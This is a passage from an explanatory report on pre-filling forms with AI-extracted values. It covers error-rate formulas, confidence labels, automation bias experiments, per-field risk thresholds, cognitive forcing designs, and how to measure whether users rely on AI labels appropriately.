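At the rates in the first two rows, the 100-field example form would end up with about 5 errors whether all its fields were pre-filled or all were left blank. Pre-filling only the 80 confident fields would reduce that to 3.8.

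Rearranging the condition shows where the difference comes from:

$$p\,(e-f)>(1-p)\,(1-d-e)$$

The left side is the errors pre-filling prevents when the suggested value is right, because people change fewer right values to wrong ones than they would mistype. The right side is the errors it adds when the suggested value is wrong, because people miss more wrong values than they would mistype. In the second row, people change right values to wrong ones exactly as often as they mistype, so pre-filling prevents no errors to offset those it adds.

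The third row uses the catch rate for underlined errors in Vertanen and Kristensson's dictation experiment. If a flag worked that well on a form and people spoiled only 1% of the right values, a flagged value would be better than a blank field. But the people in that experiment had dictated the text themselves, and flags can also make people reject right values, as misplaced doubts seem to have done in the puzzle game. On a field that is right 60% of the time, a one-point rise in $f$ cancels out a 1.5-point rise in $d$.

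The error rate for typing is also uncertain. In eHealth Africa's *Project DESTINI* (2017), data collectors entered mock vaccination dates using 12 combinations of device, date picker and confirmation method. The best combination had an estimated error rate of 2.7%, even though people had to enter each date twice until the entries agreed. Copying an invoice number obscured by a coffee stain is presumably harder. If people mistype 15% of values, as in the last row, the pre-filled field does better. However, $d$ would probably fall too, because someone who can't read a digit can't tell that the system has misread it.

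Leaving a field blank can also lead to bad data if the field is required. *Learning-Based Relaxation of Completeness Requirements for Data Entry Forms* (2023) describes software that predicts when a required field should become optional, because people with nothing to enter will type something meaningless to get past it. In tests where users filled in the fields in order, the software could prevent such entries in 20% to 64% of cases. A form that leaves doubtful fields blank should therefore accept "I don't know".

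### Time and the cost of a mistake

People pre-fill forms largely to save time, which the formula leaves out. Let $s$ be the number of seconds that pre-filling saves per field, and $h$ the harm from one error, measured as the seconds of work that would be worth spending to avoid it. Pre-filling is worthwhile when:

$$h\,\bigl[(1-p)(1-d)+pf-e\bigr]<s$$

For the doubtful field in the second row, pre-filling adds 6 errors per 100 fields. If it saves 6 seconds per field, that is 600 seconds per 100 fields, or 100 seconds for each added error. Pre-filling is then worthwhile only if avoiding an error is worth less than 100 seconds, which might be true of an optional comment but surely not of a drug dose.

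Even a wrong value can save time if it is nearly right, though a wrong date of birth does not. In the OmniFill study, the tool often formatted a phone number correctly but left in the country code. Aveni and colleagues found that people often accepted these suggestions and then fixed them, which was easier than editing the original number.

*Leveraging LLMs to Streamline the Review of Public Funding Applications* (Marques, Duarte and colleagues, 2025) reports the time savings from a real system. The Portuguese government had about 80,000 claims for energy-saving home improvements, and reviewers had to complete a checklist of more than 80 items for each. GPT-4o read the supporting documents, and the system compared them with what the applicant had entered. It marked matching items "No Verification Needed" and the others "Manual Check".

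Reviewers became about 20% more productive, and the share of applicants who appealed fell from 25.8% to 20.4%. In a test on 200 samples, the marks let reviewers skip about 76% of the field checks, and 88% of the outputs were accurate. Marques and colleagues describe most errors as minor or easy to spot, but some reviewers lost confidence in the tool after seeing them.

This was a before-and-after comparison, so practice could explain some of the improvement. The mark also had a stronger basis than an ordinary confidence score, because it meant that the applicant's figure matched a document. But a reviewer who follows a "No Verification Needed" mark won't check the value, and so will miss any error in it.

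Some errors can also do more harm than others. In the first row of the table, the 3.45% consists of 2.5% uncorrected system errors and 0.95% spoiled values. If an uncorrected system error does twice as much harm as a typing error, the pre-filled field scores 5.95 (2 × 2.5 + 0.95) against 5 for the blank. Leaving the field blank is better once a system error does more than about 1.6 times as much harm as a typing error. System errors could easily be that harmful with bank account numbers. Many account numbers contain check digits that expose a typing slip, but these don't help when the system copies the wrong supplier's number from the page, because that number is valid.

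### What people do with a blank

The formula assumes that people fill in a blank field as they would if no AI were involved. Two experiments suggest otherwise.

Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, asked 198 people whether photographs from motion-triggered cameras in the Serengeti contained an animal. An AI system had been too unsure to classify any of the 80 photographs. Each person saw 20 with each kind of message.

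| Message | Right answers |
|---|---|
| None | 58.4% |
| The AI deferred | 61.9% |
| The AI's prediction | about 56.5% |
| Both | about 59% |

(The last two figures follow from the published averages.)

People did better when they knew the AI had deferred to them, and worse when they saw its prediction. A right prediction on its own raised accuracy by 5.1 percentage points, while a wrong one lowered it by 8.7. Bondi and colleagues point out that people already tended to agree with the AI on the photographs it got right, so seeing its prediction could help them less on those than it could mislead them on the others.

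The researchers chose the photographs so that the AI was right on exactly half. If the two effects stayed the same size, showing the prediction would start to help once the AI was right more than 63% of the time. On the example form, the AI is right on 60% of the doubtful fields, just below that threshold. The experiment therefore supports hiding predictions that are little better than guesses, but not ones that are right 80% of the time.

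Bondi and colleagues believe the deferral message made people concentrate harder, though they didn't test this. They also doubt that the same pattern would hold for other tasks or for experts.

The second experiment was closer to a partly completed form, because the AI withheld some answers and showed others. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) gave 259 clinicians descriptions of hospital patients who were struggling to breathe. Each patient could have any combination of pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease, and each condition needed a different treatment.

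Clinicians judged three patients alone and then six with an AI that rated the likelihood of each condition. Half of the clinicians saw every rating. For the others, a message that the model "defers" to them replaced some of the ratings. The researchers used the answer key to choose which ratings to replace, and about 89% of those were wrong. The table covers only the conditions with those ratings.

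| What clinicians saw | Right decisions | Gave an unneeded treatment | Missed a needed treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 40% | 31% |
| The AI's rating | 50% | 55% | 41% |
| "Defers" message | 55% | 41% | 42% |

Withholding the ratings eliminated the extra unneeded treatments but not the extra missed treatments. Clinicians seem to have taken the message partly as a "no", although they had ticked a box acknowledging that the AI "may or may not believe the patient has the condition". Alternatively, the conditions the AI did rate may have come to mind more easily.

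Missed treatments rose by 13 points among clinicians who had never used a decision-support tool in practice, but by only 2 among those who had. Clinicians may learn from experience what a blank means, although the two groups also differed in age, sex and profession. The cases without AI always came first, so tiredness could explain part of the decline. The overall difference between 62% and 55% was not statistically significant.

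On a form, the equivalent mistake is to treat an empty field as "none" or "not applicable". Finnish taxpayers with pre-filled returns were similarly less likely to claim deductions that the tax office had left blank. So $e$ in the formula should be the error rate on a blank field surrounded by completed ones, which could be higher than on an empty form. A form could require the user to enter a value or select "none", but neither experiment tested this.

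A form can also leave the field empty and offer the value in a menu. *A Machine Learning Approach for Automated Filling of Categorical Fields* (2022) describes software that uses the completed fields to rank likely values for an empty one, and checks whether those fields hold enough information for a reliable suggestion. Someone who ignores the menu leaves a visible gap instead of a wrong value. But the suggestion can still sway people who read it, as GPT-4's labels did when annotators saw them as plain text.

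### Capping errors among accepted values

On some forms, nobody checks the high-confidence values, so $d$ and $f$ are both zero and the error rate is $1-p$. Accepting a value automatically then leaves fewer errors than typing it only if $1-p$ is below $e$. A developer can't observe $p$ for a single value, but can try to cap the error rate among all the values the system accepts.

Gurram (2026), in *Valid Per-Field Selective Risk Control for Document Extraction*, examines the usual way of doing this. The developer takes documents with known answers and finds the lowest threshold that keeps a slightly pessimistic estimate of the error rate within the cap $\alpha$:

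$$\frac{1+\text{wrong values above the threshold}}{1+\text{all values above the threshold}}\le\alpha$$

With a cap of 10%, a threshold that accepts 300 values passes if 29 of them are wrong (30/301, just under 10%) and fails if 30 are wrong (31/301, just over 10%).

Gurram tested the method on 13,859 fields that Claude Sonnet 5 had extracted from the text of 800 receipts. The study's automatic grading marked only 49% of the values correct, which makes this a hard test. He repeatedly split the receipts at random, set the threshold on one half and measured the errors on the other. The method failed in three ways.

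Errors cluster within documents. If the system misreads the layout of a receipt, it may get ten fields wrong at once, so those ten fields provide much less evidence than ten fields from different receipts. Clustering cut the effective amount of data roughly in half. In an earlier run on about half the fields, the error rate exceeded the 10% cap in half the splits.

Developers can also use the same data twice. When Gurram trained a flexible confidence score and set its threshold on the same fields, the system accepted 41.6% of all values, but 12.7% of those were wrong and 95% of the splits went over the cap. Using separate receipts for the two steps lowered acceptance to 26.6% and the error rate to 9.2%. (The land-record researchers ran a milder version of this risk by choosing their threshold after seeing some of the test pages.)

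The third failure comes from tied scores, because a threshold must accept or reject all values with the same score together. In one run, a software fault set one of the confidence signals to zero for every field, which cut the number of distinct scores from 1,702 to 257. The smallest group the system could accept then had an error rate above the cap, so it could guarantee almost nothing. A model that gives nearly every answer "95%" would cause the same problem.

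Fixing these faults still leaves a choice about how strong the guarantee should be. The table shows three versions with a cap of 10%.

| What the guarantee covers | Values accepted | Errors among them | Splits over the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| The average over many uses | 31.8% | 9.6% | 47.5% |
| Each use, with 90% confidence, if fields are independent | 17.1% | 6.8% | 3% |
| Each use, with 90% confidence, if receipts are independent | 6.0% | 2.0% | 0% |

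The first guarantee keeps the average error rate just under 10%, so it is no surprise that nearly half of the splits went over. A company that sets its threshold once has only one draw, and could be on the wrong side. The last guarantee is the only one whose assumptions fit the receipts, but it accepted no values at all in almost half of the splits. (It also limits the average error rate per receipt, which is a slightly different quantity.)

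The true error rates were probably lower. Three people rechecked 149 values that a version of the first system had accepted and found two wrong, or 1.3%. The automatic grading had marked many correct values as wrong, which made the thresholds stricter than they needed to be.

For each field, the system's error rate should also be compared with the user's. A system can meet a cap on its average error rate and still fill some fields less accurately than the user would. Suppose 80 accepted values have an error rate of 2% and another 20 have a rate of 17%. Together they contain 5 errors in 100, which meets a cap of 5%. But a user who typed those 20 values with an error rate of 5% would make one error, whereas the system makes 3.4.

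The average can hide errors in important fields in the same way. In *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, Lonkar (2026) proposes separate limits for critical fields such as amounts and identifiers, so that accurate addresses can't make up for wrong account numbers. The paper is theoretical and doesn't test the idea on real documents, but the arithmetic supports it.

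### Asking for the user's answer first

A form can also make people think before they see the system's value. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) showed 199 people pictures of meals and asked them to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrates in each, and a similar-tasting replacement with fewer. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time.

Some people saw the AI's suggestion immediately, with an explanation. One version of this display also stated the AI's confidence when it was unsure. Others used one of three "cognitive forcing" designs, which are meant to interrupt quick, automatic acceptance:

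- They answered first, then saw the suggestion and could change their answer.
- They saw the suggestion only if they clicked a button.
- They waited 30 seconds for the suggestion to appear.

| Design | Right ingredient when the AI was wrong | Right ingredient overall |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 49% | 42% |
| Suggestion shown immediately | 8% | 56% |
| Cognitive forcing | 27% | 57% |

Forcing helped people resist wrong suggestions, but they still did much worse than people who never saw them. Showing the AI's confidence with the immediate suggestion made no significant difference, and neither did the choice among the three forcing designs.

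Overall accuracy hardly changed because forcing seems to have made people less accurate when the AI was right. Judging from the published averages, people in those cases picked the right ingredient about 72% of the time with an immediate suggestion and 67% with forcing. In the formula's terms, forcing raised both $d$ and $f$. If those effects stayed the same, forcing would lower overall accuracy once the AI was right more than about 79% of the time, as it is for most of the confident fields on a form. This rough estimate suggests saving such designs for doubtful fields.

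People rated the forcing designs as more complex (2.95 compared with 2.64 on a five-point scale). They also liked the system slightly less and trusted the AI slightly less, though these differences could be due to chance. People who were keener to use a system tended to do worse with it when the AI was wrong. A company that picks its form design by customer satisfaction could therefore choose the one that lets the most errors through.

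Forcing doesn't always work, either. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 participants in which three forcing designs did not reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations on judgments of psychiatric patients' risk of violence. The designs were least effective for people who don't enjoy effortful thinking. Buçinca and colleagues likewise found that people who enjoy such thinking benefited more from forcing.

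Asking people to type every value first also loses the time that pre-filling saves. But it provides a second reading, like the paired models in Yi's transcription project, and the form can flag every disagreement for the user to check. That could be worth the effort for a bank account number, as long as the user can't see the system's value while typing.

### Showing the source beside the value

A less demanding design shows the part of the document the value came from. According to *AI Watchdog*, five studies with 731 participants found that explanations reduced overreliance only when they made checking the answer easier than solving the task from scratch. An image of the printed total beside the number "1,482.50" makes checking easier because the user only has to compare two numbers. A paragraph explaining why the system rated a complaint "severe" probably doesn't make checking the rating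 any easier than judging the complaint from scratch.

Lonkar recommends showing the image, the exact text and any conversion the system made. If an invoice shows "1.250,00 EUR", for example, a user who sees both the original text and the converted amount can tell whether the system misread the decimal comma. I think this is the most promising of the designs for catching transcription errors, though none of these studies tested it on pre-filled forms.

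An image of the source would help less with other errors. Suppose the system takes last year's emissions from a table instead of this year's. A tightly cropped image would show a number that matches the form but omit the column heading that reveals the mistake. People who saw the whole table in Beck and colleagues' experiment caught about 77% of such errors, so a careless crop could lead users to catch fewer. The image should include the headings, and users should be able to open the full page from it.

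Whether the system can find a value on the page helps predict whether the value is right, even before anyone checks it. In Gurram's receipts, values the system could locate were right 35 percentage points more often than values it couldn't, so a missing source is a good reason to leave the field blank. When a value matches several places equally well, Gurram divides the match score by the number of those matches.

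### Confirmations and triggered warnings

A form can ask people to confirm before they change a value or before they accept it. The lock on the British tax form made a wrong figure harder to change, and fewer people got their total right. An extra click to accept a value adds effort to accepting instead. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* lists such clicks among the ways to slow people down and reduce their reliance on AI.

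Users can click to confirm a value without checking it. A user who has to confirm 100 values will probably do it by habit after the first few, so it makes more sense to ask only about values that are doubtful or could do serious harm if wrong. Retyping a value is harder to do without looking at it, but it takes longer.

A form can also show a warning only when a value looks wrong. *USHER*, by Chen, Chen and colleagues, describes software that learns from earlier forms how the answers to different questions are related. At a clinic in Tanzania, for instance, a patient's district largely determines their region. If a clerk picks a region that doesn't fit the district, the form can colour the answer red. When the form is complete, the software repeats the questions whose answers are most likely to be wrong, which gives some of the benefit of typing everything twice for much less work.

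A follow-up, *Designing adaptive feedback for improving data entry accuracy* (2010), tested several such aids with professional clerks entering patient data from six clinics in rural Uganda. The aids cut errors by up to 78%, and their effect on entry time ranged from a 14% saving to a 6% increase. The results from the British tax forms are consistent with this, since the triggered message raised the income people declared and the permanent one had no detectable effect.

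Triggered warnings suit pre-filled forms only if they also cover values the user hasn't edited. Many forms check a field only when the user edits it, so a wrong value that the user leaves alone would never set off the warning. The software should check the values it fills in before it displays them.

A warning of this kind only catches errors that look unusual. It would flag a birth year of 1857, but not a birth date that belongs to the patient's sister. It would also flag some correct but rare answers, which people might then change. In a field where rare answers matter, such as diagnosis, the resulting increase in $f$ could outweigh the benefit of the errors caught.

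### What the design guidelines advise

*Human-AI Interaction Design Standards* (Zhao and Xu, 2025) reviews Microsoft, Google and Apple's guidelines for designing AI products, citing versions from 2019 to 2022, before today's AI models. Zhao and Xu themselves generally advise that a system tell users when a prediction is uncertain or based on incomplete data. They say this reduces the risk of over-reliance, but they cite no experiment for that claim, and the evidence on confidence displays is much more mixed.

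Microsoft's 2019 guidelines include the advice to "scope services when in doubt", which Bondi and colleagues cite as one of the ideas behind their experiment. A form would follow this advice by offering less help when the system is unsure, and could do so by leaving the field blank. The Serengeti photographs provide some evidence for the advice, but the missed treatments that Jabbour and colleagues found are a reason to test it first. The advice also doesn't specify how much doubt is enough, and deciding that requires a comparison like the one in the formula.

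## How can one test whether users of a given system trust its labels correctly?

A tester can give users pre-filled forms with known correct values and count, for each label, how many wrong values users leave in place and how many right ones they change. Missing most of the errors marked "confident" doesn't necessarily mean that users trust the labels too much, since they may still be trusting them the right amount.

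### Building the test

The tester first has to measure how accurate the labels are. Two people can transcribe a sample of documents without seeing the system's values, and a third can settle their disagreements. If 380 of 400 "confident" values are right, the true rate is probably between 92% and 97%. The range may need to be wider because, as Lonkar warns, pages from one document or invoices from one supplier may not be independent observations.

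The test forms then need wrong values under every label. The best source is the system's own mistakes, with the labels it gave them. If there are too few, the tester can plant more, but asking a language model to make them up may not work. In *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026) describe a commercial test their institute is developing to measure how well people work with an AI assistant. The assistant refused all five times they told it to state a falsehood about the test materials, and sometimes explained why, which gave the planted error away. They now insert errors with a program after the model replies.

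Each planted error should also be one the system could plausibly make with that label. A system is unlikely to label its reading of an illegible smudge "confident", so an error with that label might be a clearly printed number taken from the wrong column.

The tester randomly assigns users to one of three versions of the form:

- pre-filled values with labels
- the same values with the labels hidden
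- blank fields.

Comparing the first two shows what the labels do. The third shows how accurate users are on their own.

For each field, the software records whether the user kept the value, changed it to the right one, changed it to another wrong one, or passed it to a colleague. It should also record how long the user spent and whether they opened the source document. After the last form, the tester can ask, "Out of 100 values marked 'confident', how many do you think are right?" An answer near 95 on the example form would mean that the user understands the label, regardless of how they acted on it. Asking earlier could make people pay more attention to the labels than they normally would.

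### Counting by label

Suppose 50 clerks check the example form with labels and another 50 check it with the labels hidden. Each group sees 5,000 values in total. The results in this table are invented.

| Label | Value | Total | Kept | Changed | Changed when labels were hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | Right | 3,800 | 3,775 | 25 (0.7%) | 38 (1%) |
| Confident | Wrong | 200 | 140 | 60 (30%) | 90 (45%) |
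| Low confidence | Right | 600 | 540 | 60 (10%) | 18 (3%) |
| Low confidence | Wrong | 400 | 80 | 320 (80%) | 200 (50%) |

With labels, the undercorrection rate is 70% for values marked confident and 20% for those marked doubtful. Reporting only the 37% rate for the whole form would hide this difference.

If every corrected value is right, the finished forms average 6.1 errors with labels and 7.3 without. The labels therefore help overall, even though clerks who see them leave 30 more unflagged errors uncorrected.

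### Why acceptance should not simply match accuracy

The clerks kept 98% of the confident values, 95% of which were right, and 62% of the doubtful ones, 60% of which were right. Acceptance rates can't show whether the clerks trusted the labels correctly, even when the rates are this close to the percentages of values that were right.

If 12 of the 20 doubtful values on one form are right, a perfect checker keeps those 12 and changes the other 8, for an acceptance rate of 60%. Someone who keeps 12 values at random has the same acceptance rate, but on average only 7.2 of those are right. If they have no information to help them correct the other 8, they end up with about 7 right values out of 20.

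If 20 answers carry a label that is right 60% of the time, a user with no other knowledge does best to keep them all, which gets 12 right. The correct acceptance rate for that user is therefore 100%. This is true even of yes-or-no fields, where changing a wrong answer always makes it right. Keeping 12 of those answers at random and reversing the other 8 gets 10.4 right on average.

### Skill and willingness

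An acceptance rate mixes how well people tell wrong values from right ones with how willing they are to change a value at all. Signal detection theory separates the two. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies the theory to people who oversee AI, and Peh and colleagues use it to score people who check an AI's work.

Let $H$ be the share of wrong values that users change and $F$ the share of right values that they change. Then:

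$$d'=\Phi^{-1}(H)-\Phi^{-1}(F)\qquad\qquad c=-\tfrac12\left[\Phi^{-1}(H)+\Phi^{-1}(F)\right]$$

The function $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a share into a position on a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A higher $d'$ means that users are better at telling wrong values from right ones. A higher $c$ means that they are more reluctant to change anything. These are the scores for the two groups of clerks:

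| Values | Labels | Skill ($d'$) | Reluctance ($c$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | Hidden | 2.20 | 1.23 |
| Confident | Shown | 1.96 | 1.50 |
| Low confidence | Hidden | 1.88 | 0.94 |
| Low confidence | Shown | 2.12 | 0.22 |

On the doubtful values, the labels mainly made clerks more willing to make changes, while on the confident values clerks became more reluctant and also seemed less skilled.

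That apparent loss of skill may come from skipped fields rather than worse judgment. Clerks who skipped a third of the confident fields would change about a third fewer wrong values (60 instead of 90) and a third fewer right ones (25 instead of 38), which matches the first table. Records of viewing time and opened documents would help the tester check this explanation.

How reluctant should the clerks be? Peh and colleagues give the standard formula for the best threshold. In a simplified form, a user should change a value when what they see is at least $\beta$ times as likely for a wrong value as for a right one:

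$$\beta=\frac{P(\text{right})}{P(\text{wrong})}\times\frac{\text{harm from changing a right value}}{\text{harm from leaving a wrong one}}$$

The best level of reluctance is then $c=\ln\beta/d'$. If both mistakes are equally harmful, $\beta$ is 19 for the confident values (95/5) and 1.5 for the doubtful ones (60/40). Given the clerks' skill, the best values of $c$ are 1.50 and 0.19, and the clerks scored 1.50 and 0.22.

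By this measure, the clerks trust both labels about the right amount, even though they miss 70% of the unflagged errors. If they were more suspicious of confident values, they would spoil more right values than they would fix wrong ones. They could improve only by getting better at spotting errors. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, lists poorly designed interfaces, too little time, and gaps in attention or training among the things that make problems harder to notice.

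The verdict changes if one mistake is more harmful than the other. If leaving a wrong value is five times as bad as changing a right one, the best $c$ for confident values falls to 0.68, and the same clerks trust the labels far too much. The tester has to decide how harmful each mistake is before judging whether users trust the labels correctly.

Experiments can show a change in how often people accept an AI's answers overall, or in how well they tell right answers from wrong ones. When Cohen and colleagues tested people on law school questions, showing probabilities made them slightly less likely to accept the AI's answers, right or wrong. Showing the AI's written explanations instead seems to have helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. Compared with people who saw only the answers, those who saw explanations accepted more of the right ones (89.2% against 62.5%) and more often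 found the right answer when the AI was wrong (47.5% against 27.5%).

Signal detection scores are unreliable for one person on one form. Someone who catches all 4 unflagged errors has an $H$ of 100%, which makes $d'$ infinite. The usual correction adds half an error to the number caught and one to the total, giving 4.5 out of 5, or 90%. This makes $d'$ finite, but $H$ is still based on only four errors.

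Peh and colleagues also warn that a test that gives credit only for catching errors will reward suspicion. They recommend including true statements that look surprising. On a form, these might be a correct but rare surname or a correct but unusually large invoice total.

### Relying too much, or on the wrong values

Signal detection leaves out what the user would enter instead of the AI's answer. In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) compare each person's results with the best that person could have achieved by choosing between their own answer and the AI's. They count only cases where the two answers differ, because otherwise nobody can tell which one the person followed. The reliance level is the share of those cases in which the person goes with the AI.

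Suppose a clerk's own answers differ from the system's on 100 fields, and one of the two is always right.

| Label | Disagreements | System right | Clerk right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | 60 | 50 | 10 |
| Low confidence | 40 | 10 | 30 |

Always following the system would get 60 fields right, and always following the clerk would get 40 right. The better of these is the baseline, $R_0=60$. The best use of the labels is to follow the system on confident fields and the clerk on doubtful ones, which means following the system in 60% of disagreements. This gets 80 fields right, so the benchmark is $R=80$.

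Let $B$ be the number the clerk actually gets right, and let $R_m$ be the most they could have got right while following the system equally often. The framework divides their shortfall into two parts:

$$\text{reliance loss}=\frac{R-R_m}{R-R_0}\qquad\qquad\text{discrimination loss}=\frac{R_m-B}{R-R_0}$$

Reliance loss comes from following the system too often or too rarely. Discrimination loss comes from following it in the wrong cases. Here are three possible clerks:

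| Clerk | Follows system on confident fields | Follows system on doubtful fields | Right | Reliance loss | Discrimination loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 60 of 60 | 40 of 40 | 60 | 100% | 0% |
| Ignores the labels but accepts 60% | 36 of 60 | 24 of 40 | 52 | 0% | 140% |
| Mostly follows the labels | 54 of 60 | 16 of 40 | 68 | 25% | 35% |

The second clerk has exactly the right reliance level but gets fewer answers right than the clerk who accepts everything. The third follows the system 70 times. Someone who followed it on all 60 confident fields and only 10 doubtful ones would get 75 right. Of the 12 answers this clerk loses, 5 are therefore due to relying on the system too often and 7 to relying on it on the wrong fields.

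The second clerk needs to learn which values to trust, so telling them to trust the system more, or to trust it less, would not solve the problem.

Guo and colleagues found a similar problem when they reanalysed an experiment by Bansal and colleagues that used law school questions. Bansal and colleagues had suggested that people relied on the AI too much when it explained its answers. People did follow it somewhat too often, but this reduced their performance very little. Most of the loss in performance came from accepting its answers on the wrong questions.

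The main version of that analysis exaggerates discrimination loss because its benchmark effectively uses hindsight about which answer was right, which no real person could do. However, a more cautious version that grouped similar cases together supported the same conclusions.

One reanalysis looked at a study in which people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine. The AI was so much more accurate than people that even a perfect decision-maker would have gained almost nothing from having both answers instead of the AI's alone. A tester should check for this in advance, because if clerks filling in blank fields without suggestions are never more accurate than the system, no way of using the labels can do much better than accepting every suggestion.

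The framework requires the user's own answer, which a pre-filled form doesn't record. The tester can estimate how likely that answer is to be right from how often clerks in the group with blank fields got the same field right. A benchmark that uses only the labels may also be too low, because clerks can see the document and may recognise some errors without the label.

### Trust scores, agreement and reliance

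Simpler measures, such as agreement rates and trust questionnaires, can give the wrong answer. Suppose two clerks each change 10 of the 100 values on the example form. One corrects 10 errors and submits 98 right values, while the other changes 10 right values to wrong ones and submits only 78 right values. Both agree with the system on 90% of the values, and both might rate their trust in it at four out of five.

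These measures are still common in research. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 included subjective ratings such as trust or confidence, and 8 reported how often people agreed with the AI. The review included only studies that also had at least one measure that took account of whether the advice was right.

Self-reported confidence can rise when performance doesn't. In Cohen and colleagues' experiment with 27 people, seeing the AI's answer to a visual puzzle raised accuracy from 37.0% to 49.8% but left people's confidence about the same. Adding an explanation raised their confidence from 3.61 to 3.81 on a five-point scale, but accuracy was no higher, at 48.8%, so a questionnaire at the end would have made the explanation look more useful than it was.

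Ten of the reviewed studies used a pair of scores called relative AI reliance (RAIR) and relative self-reliance (RSR), or at least one of them:

$$\mathrm{RAIR}=\frac{\text{switched to the AI's right answer}}{\text{started wrong, AI right}}\qquad\mathrm{RSR}=\frac{\text{kept own right answer}}{\text{started right, AI wrong}}$$

These scores measure whether people changed their minds when they should have. But they leave out cases where the person and the AI were both wrong at first, and on a form those cases can make up a large share of the errors that go uncorrected.

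Researchers also give the same behaviour different names. Switching from a wrong answer to the AI's right one counts as appropriate reliance in the traditional view, but as "beneficial over-reliance" in a third approach, the "dominance view". *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) adds that the dominance view uses odds ratios, while RAIR and RSR use proportions.

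For a form, it is safer to report the undercorrection and overcorrection rates for each label, with the counts used to calculate them, so that readers who prefer a different measure can calculate it.

### Before or after seeing the value

RAIR and RSR require people to answer before they see the AI's suggestion, which makes their own answer the default.

Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, show how strong the default of keeping one's first answer can be. They pooled 10 datasets with more than 41,000 decisions, mostly about questions with two possible answers, such as whether a skin lesion was cancerous. When the AI disagreed with people's first answer, they switched only 34% of the time if the AI was right, and kept their own answer 80% of the time if it was wrong.

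Always switching to the AI's answer would have been right in about 62% of these disagreements, while people's actual choices were right in about 52%. On average, they were too reluctant to follow the AI. The same people may not be too reluctant on a pre-filled form, where doing nothing means accepting the system's value.

Whether people answer before or after seeing the AI's prediction can also change the type of mistake they make. Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment by Fogliato and colleagues in which people predicted whether defendants would be arrested again. Accuracy was similar in both orders, but people who answered first had a lower reliance loss and a slightly higher discrimination loss. This means the number of times they followed the AI was closer to the right number, but they were no better at choosing when to follow it.

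A test should therefore follow the same order of steps as the real form. Asking clerks for their own answers first would give the tester more data, but the data would be about a different task.

### Too many errors, too little feedback

Testers often plant far more errors than a real system would make, because they need enough to measure. In Beck and colleagues' experiment with emissions tables, four of the seven values that counted were wrong. Frequent errors are easier to expect, and they also change how people should behave.

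If the tester makes half of the confident values wrong, $\beta$ falls from 19 to 1, assuming equal harm. A clerk who has learned at work that "confident" values are right 95% of the time would trust them too much in the test, even though that level of trust is correct at work. A clerk who soon noticed the extra errors and checked everything would do well in the test, but the tester would learn little about their normal habits.

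A test should keep each label about as accurate as it is in real use, and add people or forms to get more data. Giving different people different errors also helps, because the result then doesn't depend on one value that is especially easy or hard.

Feedback in the test should also match the real job. If clerks normally hear about a mistake weeks later, but the test tells them immediately, they would learn about the labels faster than they do at work. Raees and Papangelis found that most studies measure one-off interactions and rarely follow how reliance changes over time. Testing clerks on the first day and again after two months of normal use would show whether they had learned what the labels mean or had stopped looking at them.

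### Who should take the test

Twenty of the 22 reviewed studies used crowd workers or other lay people, and about 45% had tasks that didn't match their participants' expertise. Seven used a simulated AI. Ordinary taxpayers are the right participants for a tax return that anyone might file, but lay people lack the knowledge that lets professionals recognise a wrong value on a hospital or accounting form, and they don't face the same consequences for missing one.

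Professionals don't necessarily use advice more wisely than crowd workers. In the datasets that Berger and colleagues pooled, people who were more accurate on their own were also more accurate with AI advice. But stronger and weaker performers did not differ systematically in how well they told right advice from wrong, or in how willing they were to follow it. The analysis compared people within each group of participants, so it doesn't directly compare professionals with crowd workers.

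Another problem is that remote participants can now ask an AI to do the checking. Peh and colleagues gave a current commercial model drafts containing errors, along with the source documents, and it corrected all the errors in all 15 runs. Anyone who pastes a form and its source into a chatbot might therefore get a nearly perfect score. A supervised session in the organisation's own software would make this harder. But if clerks are allowed to use a chatbot in their real work, the test should allow it too.

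Simulated participants are not yet a good replacement for people. When Peh and colleagues instructed an AI to play candidates who shared too much information or checked too much, it still mostly acted carefully. A test with simulated users would probably underestimate how many errors real people miss.

### How many people are enough?

Suppose a tester wants to know whether labels raise the undercorrection rate for unflagged errors from 30% to 40%. With the usual 5% significance level and 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size, the number of wrong fields needed in each condition is:

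$$n=\frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{2\bar p(1-\bar p)}+0.84\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}\right)^2}{(p_1-p_2)^2}\approx356$$

Here $p_1=0.30$, $p_2=0.40$ and $\bar p$ is their average, 0.35.

This assumes that each wrong field is independent of the others, which would be true if 356 different people each saw one. In practice, each person sees several, and a careless person is likely to miss more than one. If each person sees $m$ wrong fields and the correlation between two results from the same person is $\rho$, the tester has to multiply $n$ by:

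$$1+(m-1)\rho$$

The example form has 4 unflagged errors. With a correlation of 0.1, the multiplier is 1.3, so each condition needs 463 wrong fields, or 116 people checking one form each. With a correlation of 0.3, each condition needs 170 people. A small pilot can give a rough idea of which correlation is closer to the true value.

Having each person check five forms means fewer people but more work. Each person sees 20 unflagged errors, so with a correlation of 0.1 the test needs 52 people per condition. Planting 20 errors among the 80 confident values on a single form would also reduce the number to 52 and take a fifth of the time. But the label would then be right only 75% of the time instead of 95%, so this would no longer test the same label.

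Another option is for each clerk to check some forms with labels and others without, which removes much of the variation between people from the comparison. But clerks who have just seen labels may check differently when the labels disappear. Whichever design the tester chooses, 16 or 30 people are far too few to detect a difference of this size reliably.

### What EU law requires

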